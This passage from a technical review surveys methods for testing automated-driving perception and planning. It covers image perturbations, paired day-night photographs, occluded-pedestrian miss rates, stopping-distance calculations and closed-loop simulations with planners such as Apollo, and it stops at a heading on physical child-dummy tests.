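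The widest comparison of such edits is by Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 kinds of image change from the literature and dropped six. Rotation, shearing and reflection could make a road scene meaningless, two learned alterations produced unsuitable images, and zoom blur took too long to compute during a simulation. They applied the other 32 at five strengths, and set the maximum just below the point where they themselves could no longer understand the scene.

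They tested two systems. SegFormer is a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car, and the team ran it on rendered street scenes from a collection called Virtual KITTI. DAVE-2 is a network that steers and sets the speed directly from the camera image. It drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, which makes 50 runs per alteration in each. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. A selection of the results:

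| Alteration | SegFormer, mean overlap with the correct classes | DAVE-2, successful runs in Udacity | DAVE-2, successful runs in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Black rectangles | 0.64 | 84% | 66% |
| Impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
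| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

DAVE-2 failed in about 26% of runs in Udacity and 15% in Donkey Car, averaged over all the alterations. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that every alteration exposed failures, but zigzag lines caused none in either simulator and left SegFormer's score unchanged. More importantly, the simulators disagreed, with snow causing 35 failures in Udacity and two in Donkey Car. The team attributes this to differences in how the two simulators model the car's movement. A failure rate therefore depends on the network and the simulator as well as the image change.

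Neither system produced a separate score for pedestrians, so the study does not measure how brightness or an obstacle affects pedestrian detection. The black rectangles are the closest equivalent to the van, but they appeared at random places in the image.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also concede that many of the alterations do not represent real driving conditions. For example, no weather swaps a camera's colour channels. A second experiment suggests that even the brightness edit is a poor substitute for darkness. The team retrained DAVE-2 and tested it on 15 new roads in Udacity. It succeeded on 64% of them in normal light and on 21% under simulated moonlight or starlight. The brightness edit had lowered its success rate by only eight percentage points in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the roads and the trained network were different, but the gap is large.

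Unrealistic edits can still be useful for training. After the team retrained DAVE-2 on altered images, the model succeeded on 78% of the roads under moonlight and starlight. In testing, however, a detector's failure on an unrealistic edit is weak evidence that it will fail on the road.

### Photographing the same place by day and at night

Real photographs capture light accurately, but it is hard to photograph the same scene twice with only the light changed. Earlier collections matched day and night images by satellite positioning, so the paired images were taken metres apart and showed different traffic. In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the position error to centimetres on a closed 69-acre test site at Chang'an University in China.

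A person first drove the route at about 14 km/h while the car recorded its position and speed. The car then drove the route by itself, once by day and once at night. It located itself by comparing its lidar data with a detailed map of the site, and steering software kept it on the recorded path. A program matched each daytime image with the night image taken from the nearest position and kept the pair only if the two positions were within 5 cm of each other. Eight days of driving produced over 60,000 images and 13,811 pairs. Four people then spent five hours each removing pairs in which something had moved or the alignment was still poor, which left 9,538 pairs.

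The other cars on the site were parked, so the team could control their lights as well as the street lamps. It created twelve night arrangements by turning on the lamps on both sides of the road, one side or neither, and varying the lights on the parked cars, such as dipped beam and full beam. This is close to what the van family needs, because only the light differs between arrangements.

Wang's team used the images mainly to test software that brightens night photographs. The four tasks were brightening the DarkDriving images, brightening night images from the public nuScenes collection, drawing boxes around cars in the image, and locating road users in three dimensions. To draw the boxes, the team used the detector YOLOv11. They measured its average precision, which combines missed cars and false detections over all confidence thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector.

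| Input to the detector | YOLOv11 trained on general photographs | YOLOv11 trained further on daytime DarkDriving images |
|---|---|---|
| Original night image | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| Brightened with Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Brightened with SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |

Further training on daytime images of the same site nearly halved the score at night. Developers can therefore make a detector worse in the dark while improving it for daylight, and a daytime test would not reveal this. Retinexformer's images were much closer to the daytime photographs than the originals were, but using them also nearly halved the general detector's score, so an image that looks better to a person isn't necessarily easier for a detector.

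The score of 0.550 may be too high because Wang and colleagues split each sequence at random into training and test images, so a test image can show the same parked car from almost the same position as a training image. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists splitting consecutive video frames between training and test data as a common violation of independence. The gains on nuScenes were smaller. In the three-dimensional task, SNR-Aware raised the precision of a camera-only system from 0.134 to 0.148 and that of a system with camera and radar from 0.435 to 0.481.

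For pedestrian testing, DarkDriving is more useful as a method than as a source of results. The team labelled only cars, because the closed site had few other road users. It also reported no detection score for the daytime images, so the pairs do not yet show how much darkness lowers a detector's score, which is the comparison they suit best. The low speed avoided motion blur, one of the main difficulties of taking images at night at 40 km/h. A tester could still put a dummy beside a parked van on such a site and photograph both under all twelve arrangements.

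### Changing the light with a learned model

A learned model can make changes to an image that simple editing cannot, such as adding the glow of a street lamp and its reflection on a wet road. DeepRoad, another tool from 2018, used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Newer systems mostly use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step.

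A model used to change the light in an image may also change other things. Lambertenghi and colleagues considered two kinds of learned alteration and excluded both, because one worked only on images similar to its training data and the other added exaggerated textures and colours.

DarkDriving makes it possible to measure such errors because it includes real daytime photographs for comparison. Wang and colleagues used ControlNet, a method for steering a diffusion model, to turn night images into daytime ones. ControlNet beat the other methods on three of the four scores computed from the image alone. But its mean squared error against the real daytime photographs was about 35 times that of SNR-Aware. The team describes this as hallucination, meaning the model added plausible details that were not there.

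A tester who wants to turn noon into night would use such a model in the opposite direction. Invented detail is just as dangerous there, because someone who checks only whether the image looks realistic may not notice that the old label no longer fits. Learned relighting is therefore best for producing many images, once the tester has checked its output against matched photographs from the same camera. Simple editing is still better for adding an obstacle, because the tester needs to know exactly what has changed.

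### Results for partly hidden pedestrians

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* collects log-average miss rates for ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022, measured on CityPersons, a set of street photographs. For the standard "reasonable" group, pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, the miss rates ranged from 8.7% to 11.0%. For pedestrians who were less than 65% visible, they ranged from 32.6% to 53.3% across the nine detectors with published results.

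Detectors that look equally good on the standard group can therefore differ greatly on the pedestrians who matter in the van example. BGCNet was slightly better than Cascade R-CNN on the standard group (8.8% against 9.2%) but clearly worse on heavily hidden pedestrians (43.9% against 36.9%). Performance also worsens sharply when less than 65% of a pedestrian is visible. The detector CSP scored 7.3% for pedestrians at least 90% visible, 10.4% for those between 65% and 90% visible, and 49.3% for those less visible. This last group is broad enough to include both a child with half the body in view and one with only a foot showing.

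Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used photographs in which annotators had marked 17 body landmarks, including joints, eyes and ears, as visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22% of all pedestrians on average. A hidden landmark on the lower body was associated with a miss rate 21.1 percentage points higher, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A hidden ankle added about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN but about 33 for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector not specially trained on pedestrians.

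The figure for the head is less reassuring than it seems because the annotators also marked a point as hidden when the person's own body blocked it. Someone walking away from the camera therefore has hidden eyes but a fully visible head. The lower-body result is easier to apply. A parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, while the edge of a van hides one side of the whole body, so the two may produce different miss rates even when the same fraction of the body is visible. This is still a hypothesis because the study did not hold that fraction constant, but a test family could check it by matching the fraction and changing only the occluder.

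Low visibility can also reduce a detector's confidence without preventing detection. In examples from *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a standard detector responded weakly or not at all to people partly hidden behind obstacles. The weak responses would count as detections only if the confidence threshold were low enough.

### Night and occlusion together

At night, detectors seem mainly to miss people rather than report people who aren't there. In a manual check of 300 mobile-robot frames in *MobileOcc* (2025), the share of pedestrians detected fell in the dark, but nearly all detections were still correct. Mobile robots have different surroundings and cameras from cars, but one would expect this pattern if darkness mostly removes information.

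Night and occlusion are likely to be worse together than their separate effects would suggest. An idealised detector could add up the difference between the pedestrian and the background over all visible pixels. If each pixel has independent noise, the detector's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the contrast multiplied by the square root of the visible area. If this ratio is 20 for a fully visible child by day, hiding half the child reduces it to 14, and cutting the contrast to a third reduces it to 6.7. A detector with a threshold of 5 still finds the child in either case, but misses the child when both changes together reduce the ratio to 4.7. A neural network doesn't work exactly like this, but any fixed threshold can produce the same effect.

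Published results rarely show how darkness and occlusion together affect detection. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) tests a detector that combines ordinary and thermal images on KAIST, a dataset that includes day and night recordings and labels occlusion as none, partial or heavy. It reports miss rates for day and night and, separately, for each level of occlusion, but it omits the most informative figure, the miss rate for heavily occluded pedestrians at night. Anyone with the detector's output could calculate this from the existing recordings and labels.

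Even a full table from street recordings would reflect differences other than light and occlusion. Where developers collect their training images can matter as much as the light. In *Occlusion for Free*, a detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 0.88 on KITTI and 0.45 on 350 frames from Lagos, while one trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 on the same Lagos frames. If a collection's night images come from different streets than its daytime images, the streets may account for part of the apparent effect of darkness.

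### Children, skin tone and posture

Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarise earlier studies of which pedestrians are most at risk. In these studies, detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, while the miss rate for women was only 1.19% higher than for men. One study found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. Another found stronger biases at night, but it had fewer than 5,000 labelled pedestrians per dataset.

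The result for children probably partly reflects their size. A child 1.1 m tall at 15 m has the same height in the image as a 1.75 m adult at 24 m. A tester can check whether size explains the result by placing an adult model at 24 m under the same light and comparing the results. If the detector finds the adult but not the child, the cause is something other than height in pixels, such as body proportions or a lack of children in the training data. The vehicle has to stop for the child at 15 m whatever the cause.

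The evidence on skin tone is harder to interpret. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, but a false detection has no person in it, so it can't be assigned to a skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only missed pedestrians. A test family could give a clearer answer by changing a digital pedestrian's skin tone while keeping the clothes, pose and light the same. Clothing has to stay fixed because it covers most of the body and may affect contrast at night more than skin does.

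Of the attributes in this group, Khoshkdahan and colleagues themselves measured only posture. At the 0.25 threshold, detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the camera, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. They also missed people with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. These differences kept the same direction when the team left out small figures. The child beside the van is side-on, which makes detection harder, but is also striding, which makes it easier. A generator that slid a standing figure across the road would therefore make the test harder than the real event, for reasons unrelated to light or the van.

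### A 70% limit on occlusion

Testers can score a detector on hidden pedestrians only if the dataset includes them. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how to write and check requirements for a driving dataset under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. One of their example requirements limits the occlusion of labelled pedestrians to 70%. The accompanying checks accept a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden and reject one who is 70.1% hidden. The limit illustrates how to test boundary values and is not part of the specification.

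Such a limit is sensible because annotators cannot reliably draw a box around a whole person when they can see only a shoe, and bad labels make both training and scoring worse. In the van example, however, the limit excludes every frame in which less than 30% of the child is visible, which is about the first 0.06 seconds after the child comes into view. On the wet road, that is more than half of the 0.1-second margin. The "reasonable" group in CityPersons requires 65% visibility, so it excludes the first 0.12 seconds, which is longer than the whole margin.

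An adult walking behind a parked car, with only a sixth of the body showing above the roof, is 83% occluded. The 70% limit excludes every frame of this walk, although the head is always in view. A detector that recognised a head above a roof could warn the planner several seconds before the person stepped out. Tests on a dataset with this limit would not count those early detections, and developers who trained on the dataset would have no examples of them.

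Generated images remove the main reason for the limit, because the position of the whole body is known. *Occlusion for Free* measured the visibility of 3,293 pedestrians in simulated scenes by rendering each scene again without the obstacles. A tester who can do this should keep the frames in which the pedestrian is nearly hidden and report them as a separate group.

### From single images to detection delay

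Image experiments are good at isolating a detector's response to one change, but they leave out tracking, braking and time. The miss rate is the share of images in which the detector fails to find the pedestrian. It doesn't measure how long the detector takes to find a particular pedestrian, which affects the vehicle's chance of stopping.

Suppose that a detector misses half of all partly hidden pedestrians, that the camera takes ten images a second, and that the planner acts only after three detections in a row. If misses are independent from one image to the next, three detections in a row take 14 images on average, or about 1.4 seconds, which is longer than the reaction window of 1.22 seconds. If they are not independent, the detector may find half of the pedestrians in every image and the other half in none. The planner can then act within three images for the first half and never for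 the second. The miss rate is 50% in both cases, so testing on unrelated photographs cannot distinguish them.

Testers cannot use DarkDriving to tell them apart either, because matching and manual selection removed so many frames that the remaining images no longer form continuous sequences. Wang and colleagues treat each image pair separately. To measure detection delay, a tester needs every frame from the moment of exposure onwards, and a tracker to link the detections.

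The results from Lambertenghi and colleagues also show that image scores and driving performance can differ widely. Impulse noise was one of the two most damaging alterations for SegFormer, but DAVE-2 completed at least 96% of its runs with it. Snow hardly affected SegFormer but caused most of DAVE-2's runs in Udacity to fail. Some difference is expected because the two networks do different jobs, but even with the same detector, the outcome depends on how the rest of the car uses its output. At 40 km/h and ten images a second, a car that brakes on the first detection starts to slow down at least 2.2 m earlier than one that waits for the third.

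## Closed-loop simulation of a pedestrian leaving cover

Whether those 2.2 m save the child depends on how much road the car has left. A closed-loop test can measure this, and a short calculation shows beforehand which cases a car could possibly pass.

### The stopping condition

Suppose a car travels at speed v and would hit the child one reaction window, W, after exposure if it did nothing. At exposure, it is a distance vW from the point of contact. The car keeps its speed for a total delay t, which covers detecting the child, deciding to brake and applying the brakes, and it travels vt in that time. Braking at a constant deceleration a then takes a further v²/(2a). The car stops in time if vt + v²/(2a) is no more than vW. Dividing by v gives the condition:

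W ≥ t + v/(2a)

For a car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and braking at 8 m/s², v/(2a) is 0.69 seconds. If W is 1.0 seconds and the total delay t is 0.3 seconds, the car stops with about 6 cm to spare. If the delay is 0.5 seconds, the car has 5.6 m left when it starts to brake but needs 7.7 m. Its speed on impact is √(v² − 2av(W − t)), which is 5.9 m/s or about 21 km/h.

The longest permissible delay for a window of 1.0 seconds depends strongly on speed and grip:

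| Speed | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.17 s |
| 40 km/h | 0.31 s | Cannot stop |
| 50 km/h | 0.13 s | Cannot stop |

The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. If the deceleration instead rises steadily over 0.6 seconds, the effect is similar to adding 0.3 seconds of delay, which would use up the whole allowance at 40 km/h on a dry road.

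A car that violates the condition can still miss the child, because the child keeps moving. In the example with a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking makes the car arrive 0.15 seconds later, and a child moving at 2 m/s covers another 0.3 m in that time. That would save a child who was almost clear of the car, but not one in front of the middle of the bonnet. The car might also steer around the child, which the condition leaves out.

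### Longer delays and shorter windows

The reaction window depends only on the positions and speeds of the car, the child and the van, so light does not change it. Poor light can lengthen the delay, because the detector may need more frames to find the child. The van mainly affects the window. If it stood about 0.4 m farther into the road, the child would come into view later, and the window in the van example would shrink from 1.22 to about 1.0 seconds.

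Suppose that the total delay is 0.3 seconds at noon and 0.5 seconds at dawn (both figures are invented). The car then needs a window of 0.99 seconds at noon and 1.19 seconds at dawn:

| Light | Van in its original place (W = 1.22 s) | Van 0.4 m farther out (W = 1.0 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Noon (t = 0.3 s) | Stops | Just stops |
| Dawn (t = 0.5 s) | Just stops | Hits the child at 21 km/h |

The car would stop every time if a tester changed only the light or only the van, so the test has to control both to find the collision. None of the simulation studies below measured how much low sun or darkness adds to the delay, but they did control the window, the perception errors or the other road users.

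### Setting the moments of exposure and contact

Recorded traffic rarely contains a suitable encounter. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, replayed 33,648 recordings from Waymo's public motion dataset and found only three in which a hidden road user was on course to hit a car that did not respond to it. In those three, the car had between 4.0 and 6.7 seconds to react, long enough for almost any car to stop. The team therefore inserted a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into the recordings and controlled when it came into view and when it would reach the car.

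OnCue defines the contact time and the exposure time with a reference car, so that cautious and fast planners face the same test. The reference car follows the recorded route and reacts to the recorded traffic but ignores the inserted hazard. The contact time is when the outlines of the reference car and the hazard first touch. The exposure time is the first of three consecutive frames, a tenth of a second apart, in which a straight line from a sensor 2.3 m above the road reaches the hazard's centre or one of its corners.

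A request specifies a contact point and a reaction window. OnCue calculates when the reference car will reach that point and subtracts the window to get the exposure time. It then finds the first point on the hazard's route that the car can see at that moment, and works back to a hidden starting position from which the hazard can reach both points on time. A neural network trained on recorded traffic generates 64 trajectories from each starting position. OnCue discards any that break a rule, for example because the hazard comes into view too late or exceeds a speed limit for that kind of road user.

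The test would need to control when exposure and contact happen, as well as the window between them. If exposure and contact are both half a second late, the window is still right, but the encounter happens at a different point in the surrounding traffic.

| Hazard | Requests with a workable hidden start | Of these, requests with a valid trajectory | Of the valid trajectories, both times within 0.2 s |
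|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 22.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| Cyclist | 16.5% | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Vehicle | 13.4% | 43.3% | 90.1% |

The last column is the main result, but a trajectory counts as valid only if its window is already within 0.2 seconds of the request, so OnCue had removed many of the worst timing errors before the team calculated these percentages. Multiplying across the rows shows that about 20% of all pedestrian requests and 5% of vehicle requests led to a test with both times correct. Stronger evidence that the method itself controls the timing for pedestrians comes from a random tenth of the requests with a hidden start. Before any check, the network's first choice met both times in 97.1% of pedestrian cases and 45.1% of vehicle cases.

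A pedestrian in OnCue may move at up to 12.3 m/s, Usain Bolt's top speed, although the method favors more typical motion where possible. A tester who wanted ordinary walkers would have to set a much lower limit.

Ma and colleagues also compared OnCue with five other generators on 2,624 vehicle requests. OnCue matched the requested window in 92.8% of them, and the best of the others did so in 42.1%. This comparison favours OnCue because the team chose only requests for which OnCue had already produced a valid trajectory, and because the other generators do not accept requested times. OnCue's lead was much smaller over all 6,054 vehicle requests with a hidden start in the same part of the data, at 40.2% to 27.3%.

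### Hazards that a car can avoid only by anticipating them

Ma and colleagues searched a library of 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would have kept the reference car safe, to find out which hazards a car could avoid at all. The manoeuvres combine braking, accelerating, swerving and changing lanes. If a manoeuvre that started at exposure worked, they labelled the test Reactive. If none did, they repeated the search from the earlier moment at which the car would have seen the hazard if the obstacles had been transparent, and labelled the test Anticipatory if this search succeeded.

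The stopping condition is a simple version of the first search, with braking as the only manoeuvre. The search uses the future movements of all other road users and responds immediately at exposure, so the Reactive label is an optimistic estimate of what a real system could do. When the team delayed the response by 0.3 seconds, 88% of the 216 Reactive pedestrian tests still had a safe manoeuvre. With a 0.5-second delay, 82% did.

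Ma and colleagues ran 515 tests with PDM-Closed, a planner that simulates several possible paths and chooses the one with the best score. In 56 tests, it collided when obstacles hid the hazard but avoided the hazard when the obstacles were transparent. The obstacles contributed to all 56 collisions, but the labels distinguish those that a better response might have prevented. In 35, the reference car could still have avoided the hazard after it came into view, so a better response at that point might have been enough. In 20, the reference car would have needed to see the hazard earlier, and in one the search found no safe manoeuvre.

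Whether a hazard is avoidable also depends on how fast the car approaches. When the team made the reference car drive 20% slower, only 54% of the Anticipatory pedestrian tests kept their label, and nearly all the others became Reactive. This matches the stopping condition, since a lower speed reduces v/(2a). A car that slows down before passing a parked van can therefore avoid hitting some pedestrians that a faster car could not avoid.

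However, a more cautious planner makes less progress. In the Anticipatory pedestrian tests, a simple planner based on a standard car-following formula hit the pedestrian every time, while a version that aimed for 30% of the normal speed hit the pedestrian in only 12% of tests. With the pedestrian removed, the slower version covered a median of 24 m in four seconds, compared with 41 m for the original.

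### Why a longer window can mean more collisions

A longer window should make a test easier. To check this, Ma and colleagues generated the same 291 situations with windows of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. They tested PDM-Closed and LatentDriver, a planner that learned to drive from recordings. These are the shares of situations that ended in a collision:

| Planner and hazard | 1-second window | 3-second window |
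|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, pedestrian | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| PDM-Closed, cyclist | 59.1% | 5.5% |
| PDM-Closed, vehicle | 92.1% | 0% |
| LatentDriver, pedestrian | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| LatentDriver, cyclist | 66.0% | 82.1% |
| LatentDriver, vehicle | 76.2% | 93.7% |

With the extra time, PDM-Closed avoided the hazard, whereas LatentDriver collided more often. In 29 cyclist situations, LatentDriver avoided the cyclist with a 1-second window but hit the cyclist with a 3-second window. In the 1-second runs, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car at exposure, so it may have passed before the cyclist arrived. In the 3-second runs of the same situations, its median peak braking was zero. A tester who checked only for collisions could have mistaken these early passes for good responses.

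The hazard's speed may also have influenced both trends. OnCue kept the route and the contact point the same but made the hazard move faster when the window was shorter. Over the same distance, a 1-second window requires three times the average speed of a 3-second one. The comparison therefore changes the underlying action as well as the time available. In a test family, the child's pace stays fixed, so the tester has to change the window by moving the van.

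Ma and colleagues also used the safe manoeuvres to retrain LatentDriver. Its collision rate in Reactive tests was 23.7%, compared with 78.4% for a version retrained only on ordinary recordings. But it also drove more slowly, covering 58.4 m in eight seconds when there was no hazard, compared with 71.1 m for the other version. Slowing the other version until it covered the same distance produced 57% of the improvement, so better responses account for at most the remaining 43%.

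The retrained planner also exposed a weakness of replayed traffic. In 148 encounters already in the recordings, it made contact with the other road user in 23.4% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the version trained on ordinary recordings. Most of the additional contacts came from behind, because the recorded vehicles could not brake when the planner slowed down. Recorded road users cannot react to inserted hazards either, and in the comparison of generators, 45.7% of OnCue's vehicle trajectories ran into some other recorded road user. The pedestrian and cyclist trends held without the 124 of 644 closed-loop tests that contained such a contact, but too few vehicle tests remained to check the vehicle results properly.

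A more basic limit for the van example is that OnCue does not model light. It determines visibility by straight lines of sight and gives the planner the exact position of every road user not hidden by an obstacle, so the test would be the same at noon and at dawn. OnCue therefore tests planning under occlusion, and its results cannot show how long a camera and detector would take to find a child in the glare.

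### Searching for collisions with Baidu's Apollo

In an earlier study, *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues tested more of the driving software at once by connecting Apollo 6.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, to the SVL simulator. They looked for cases in which Apollo hit a pedestrian crossing from the right, varying the pedestrian's path and speed, the colours of the road users, the time of day and the weather, including rain, fog and wetness.

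Their genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best cases and changes them at random, searched for cases with low scores. The score was the sum of the distances between the car and the other road users at every time step, minus the distance the car had travelled and 1,000 points for each collision. The algorithm was limited to 200 runs of about ten seconds each. It found twice as many collisions as random testing with the same limit, and its collisions differed more from one another.

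Many of the collisions did not recur when the team repeated the runs with the same settings, mainly because Apollo does not always behave the same way. The score also did not account for whether Apollo could have stopped in time. Although the title refers to pedestrian detection, the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of the road users, so changing the time of day could not make the pedestrian harder to detect, even in the pictured collision that takes place on a rainy night.

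In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) gave Apollo 7.0 simulated camera images and lidar points, so its own neural networks had to find the road users. Their fuzzer, a program that runs software on many randomly altered inputs, could add or remove a road user, swap two of them, move one by a metre, change its speed or turn it by 90°. It kept a new scene that activated parts of the neural networks that the previous scene had not. In a separate experiment, it kept a new scene if Apollo missed more road users.

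Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 five-second simulations, 300 for each combination of sensors and search goal. With both camera and lidar, and with network activity guiding the search, the median recall was 0.6, so in half of the runs Apollo missed at least four in ten road users on average. They write six in ten, but that would be a recall of 0.4. In the median run, Apollo detected cars in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%. These figures do not apply to ordinary traffic because the search selected the scenes. The team made sure that the road users were within range but does not mention checking whether one hid another.

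To see whether the misses led to accidents, Pham and colleagues extended selected simulations to 45 seconds. They describe eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four runs in which the car ended up in the wrong place, although they give the total as 11 runs. In one collision, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames over four seconds, and did so reliably only from about half a second before impact. Braking at 8 m/s² for half a second reduces the car's speed by only 14 km/h.

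Another collision involved a deer that Apollo never detected. When the team replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo avoided the collision. This suggests that the deer's size or shape caused the failure, but it doesn't show which. The difference matters for children, who are shorter than adults but have much the same shape.

Some failures involved planning as well as perception. Apollo plans a path around a pedestrian it has detected more than 15 m away. At closer range, it stops only if the pedestrian is on the path it has already planned. If it first detects the pedestrian at 12 m, just beside that path, it may drive past much too closely even when there is still time to stop.

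### Injecting perception errors

Rendering camera images and lidar points for thousands of runs takes a lot of computing power. A perception error model avoids this rendering. It takes the true list of road users from the simulator, removes some of them, shifts the positions of others and passes the altered list to the planner. Sun and colleagues avoided rendering in a similar way when they tested the shuttle.

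In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such models by running Apollo's perception software on 1,000 street recordings from the nuScenes collection, each 20 seconds long. They compared its output with the labels and grouped the results by the road user's direction (in 30° sectors), distance (in 10 m steps) and visible fraction (in four bands, the lowest being 0–40%). Each combination has its own detection probability and typical position errors. Where a combination had little data, they used a statistical method that drew on neighbouring combinations.

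The chance of detecting a road user also depends on whether the system detected it in the previous step. The models can therefore reproduce long runs of misses, which do not show up in an overall miss rate.

The team built one model for the camera alone, one for lidar alone and one for camera, lidar and radar together. It then simulated a pedestrian stepping in front of the car on a straight road, timed to cause a collision if the car did nothing. Over 500 runs per model, the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera-only model and in none with the other two.

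Detection rates were similar, but the camera model placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision. Miss rates from image experiments would not have revealed this danger. With a slower vehicle ahead, the share of near approaches fell to 59.0%, which Piazzoni and colleagues attribute to slower driving.

The camera-only result may be too pessimistic. The team matched detections with labels up to 10 m away, so some detections may have been matched to the wrong person, which would make the position errors look larger than they were. The labels were also half a second apart. In the van example, that is almost all the time available to detect the child and brake, so the data contain little information about the frames that matter most. Comparing the modelled errors with the real ones is only a partial check, and the team notes that properly validating a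 model built from real recordings would require physical tests.

These models do not distinguish between day and night. A tester could fit them separately to recordings from noon, dawn and night, but it would be difficult to find enough data for each combination of light, distance and visibility. A group such as "dawn, 10 to 20 m ahead, less than 40% visible" might contain only a few pedestrians, and adding data from brighter conditions would hide the effect of low light.

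### The pedestrian behind the parked truck

*CoPEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2022) describes a related experiment that is closer to the van example. A parked truck hid a pedestrian near a bus shelter. Apollo approached at about 10 m/s, and the pedestrian started walking at 1 m/s when the car was 20 m away. If the car did not respond, they would collide about two seconds later. The team chose these values so that a car with perfect information could be expected to stop, while one with serious perception errors might not. Apollo did not swerve, so it could avoid the pedestrian only by braking.

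The experiment compares three kinds of information. In the first, Apollo receives the true position of every road user, including those behind the truck. In the second, the chance of detecting the pedestrian equals the fraction of the pedestrian that is visible, and a random error shifts the detected position, typically by about a metre in each direction. In the third, 20 roadside or vehicle-mounted sensor units send Apollo what they detect from other angles, with a delay of 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

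At 10 m/s and 8 m/s², the v/(2a) term in the stopping condition is about 0.6 seconds, so a car that brakes as soon as it receives the information should still have room to stop if the information arrives up to 1.4 seconds after the pedestrian sets off. A delay of 1.5 seconds would be too long. With gentler braking at 4 m/s², the limit would be 0.75 seconds, so a delay of 1 second would also be too long.

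The simulation sets the chance of detection equal to the visible fraction of the pedestrian's body. This assumption is convenient for comparing designs, but it is not based on measurements, and a real detector might miss a pedestrian until half the body was in view.

### Finding the cause of a collision by rerunning the case

A tester can combine these methods to find out why a car hit the child. The tester first repeats the case with perfect perception, so the planner immediately receives the exact position of every road user in view, but the van still hides the child. If the car still hits the child, the tester keeps perfect perception and makes the van transparent to the sensors but still solid, so the car cannot drive through it.

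| Perfect perception, van hides the child | Perfect perception, van transparent | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Not needed | A perception error contributed |
| Collision | No collision | The van hid the child for too long for this planner |
| Collision | Collision | The cause lies in planning, braking or an encounter that no car could avoid |

Perception errors and occlusion have to be removed separately. In the parked-truck experiment, the configuration with the true positions removes both at once, so comparing it with the error model alone cannot show which of the two mattered. OnCue isolates the effect of occlusion, because its planners receive exact positions whether or not the obstacles are transparent, but it has no perception errors to remove.

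The tester can follow up each result in the table. If perfect perception prevents the collision, the tester can restore only the missed detections, then only the position errors. In the jaywalking experiment, this would test directly whether the camera model's position errors were enough to cause the near approaches. If the collision disappears only when the van is transparent, the tester can use the stopping condition or a search of possible manoeuvres to check whether the planner still had time to respond after the pedestrian came into view, as it often did in OnCue.

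A distance trigger can distort the comparison, because a car that sees through the van may slow down earlier and so change when the child sets off. In 140 of OnCue's Reactive cyclist tests, replacing the trigger with a fixed starting time lowered PDM-Closed's collision rate by 15 percentage points, even though the obstacles hid just as much. With the fixed time, hiding the cyclist still raised the rate by 7.9 points. A tester can record the child's starting time in the original run and reuse it, but should check that the car still arrives at about the same time as the child.

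One rerun is not enough if the system behaves randomly, as Apollo did in tests by Ebadi and colleagues. If a case causes a collision in half of all runs, a single rerun without one means very little. Ten collision-free reruns in a row would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand. The tester should therefore repeat both the original and the changed case and compare their collision rates.

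The tester should also record what input the planner receives. In the Anticipatory pedestrian tests, making the obstacles transparent reduced PDM-Closed's collision rate from 83.8% to 53.5% but left LatentDriver's at 73.9%. LatentDriver's input covered only an area of 80 by 20 m around the car, and Ma and colleagues think that some visible hazards were outside it, so the unchanged rate does not prove that LatentDriver failed to respond to pedestrians in its input. Labelling those runs "perfect perception" would be misleading.

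Finally, a collision can have more than one necessary cause. In the example with the invented delays, the car hits the child only at dawn with the van standing farther out. Either rerunning the case at noon or moving the van back would prevent the collision. A tester who stopped after the first successful change and called the other condition harmless would be wrong.

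## Physical tests and their agreement with simulation

Testers can't make a van transparent or give a car perfect perception on a test track, so they have fewer ways than in simulation to find out why a car hit a child dummy. But track tests use real light, cameras and brakes. An engineer learns little about a car from a simulated pass unless the car would also pass on the track.

### A child dummy behind parked cars

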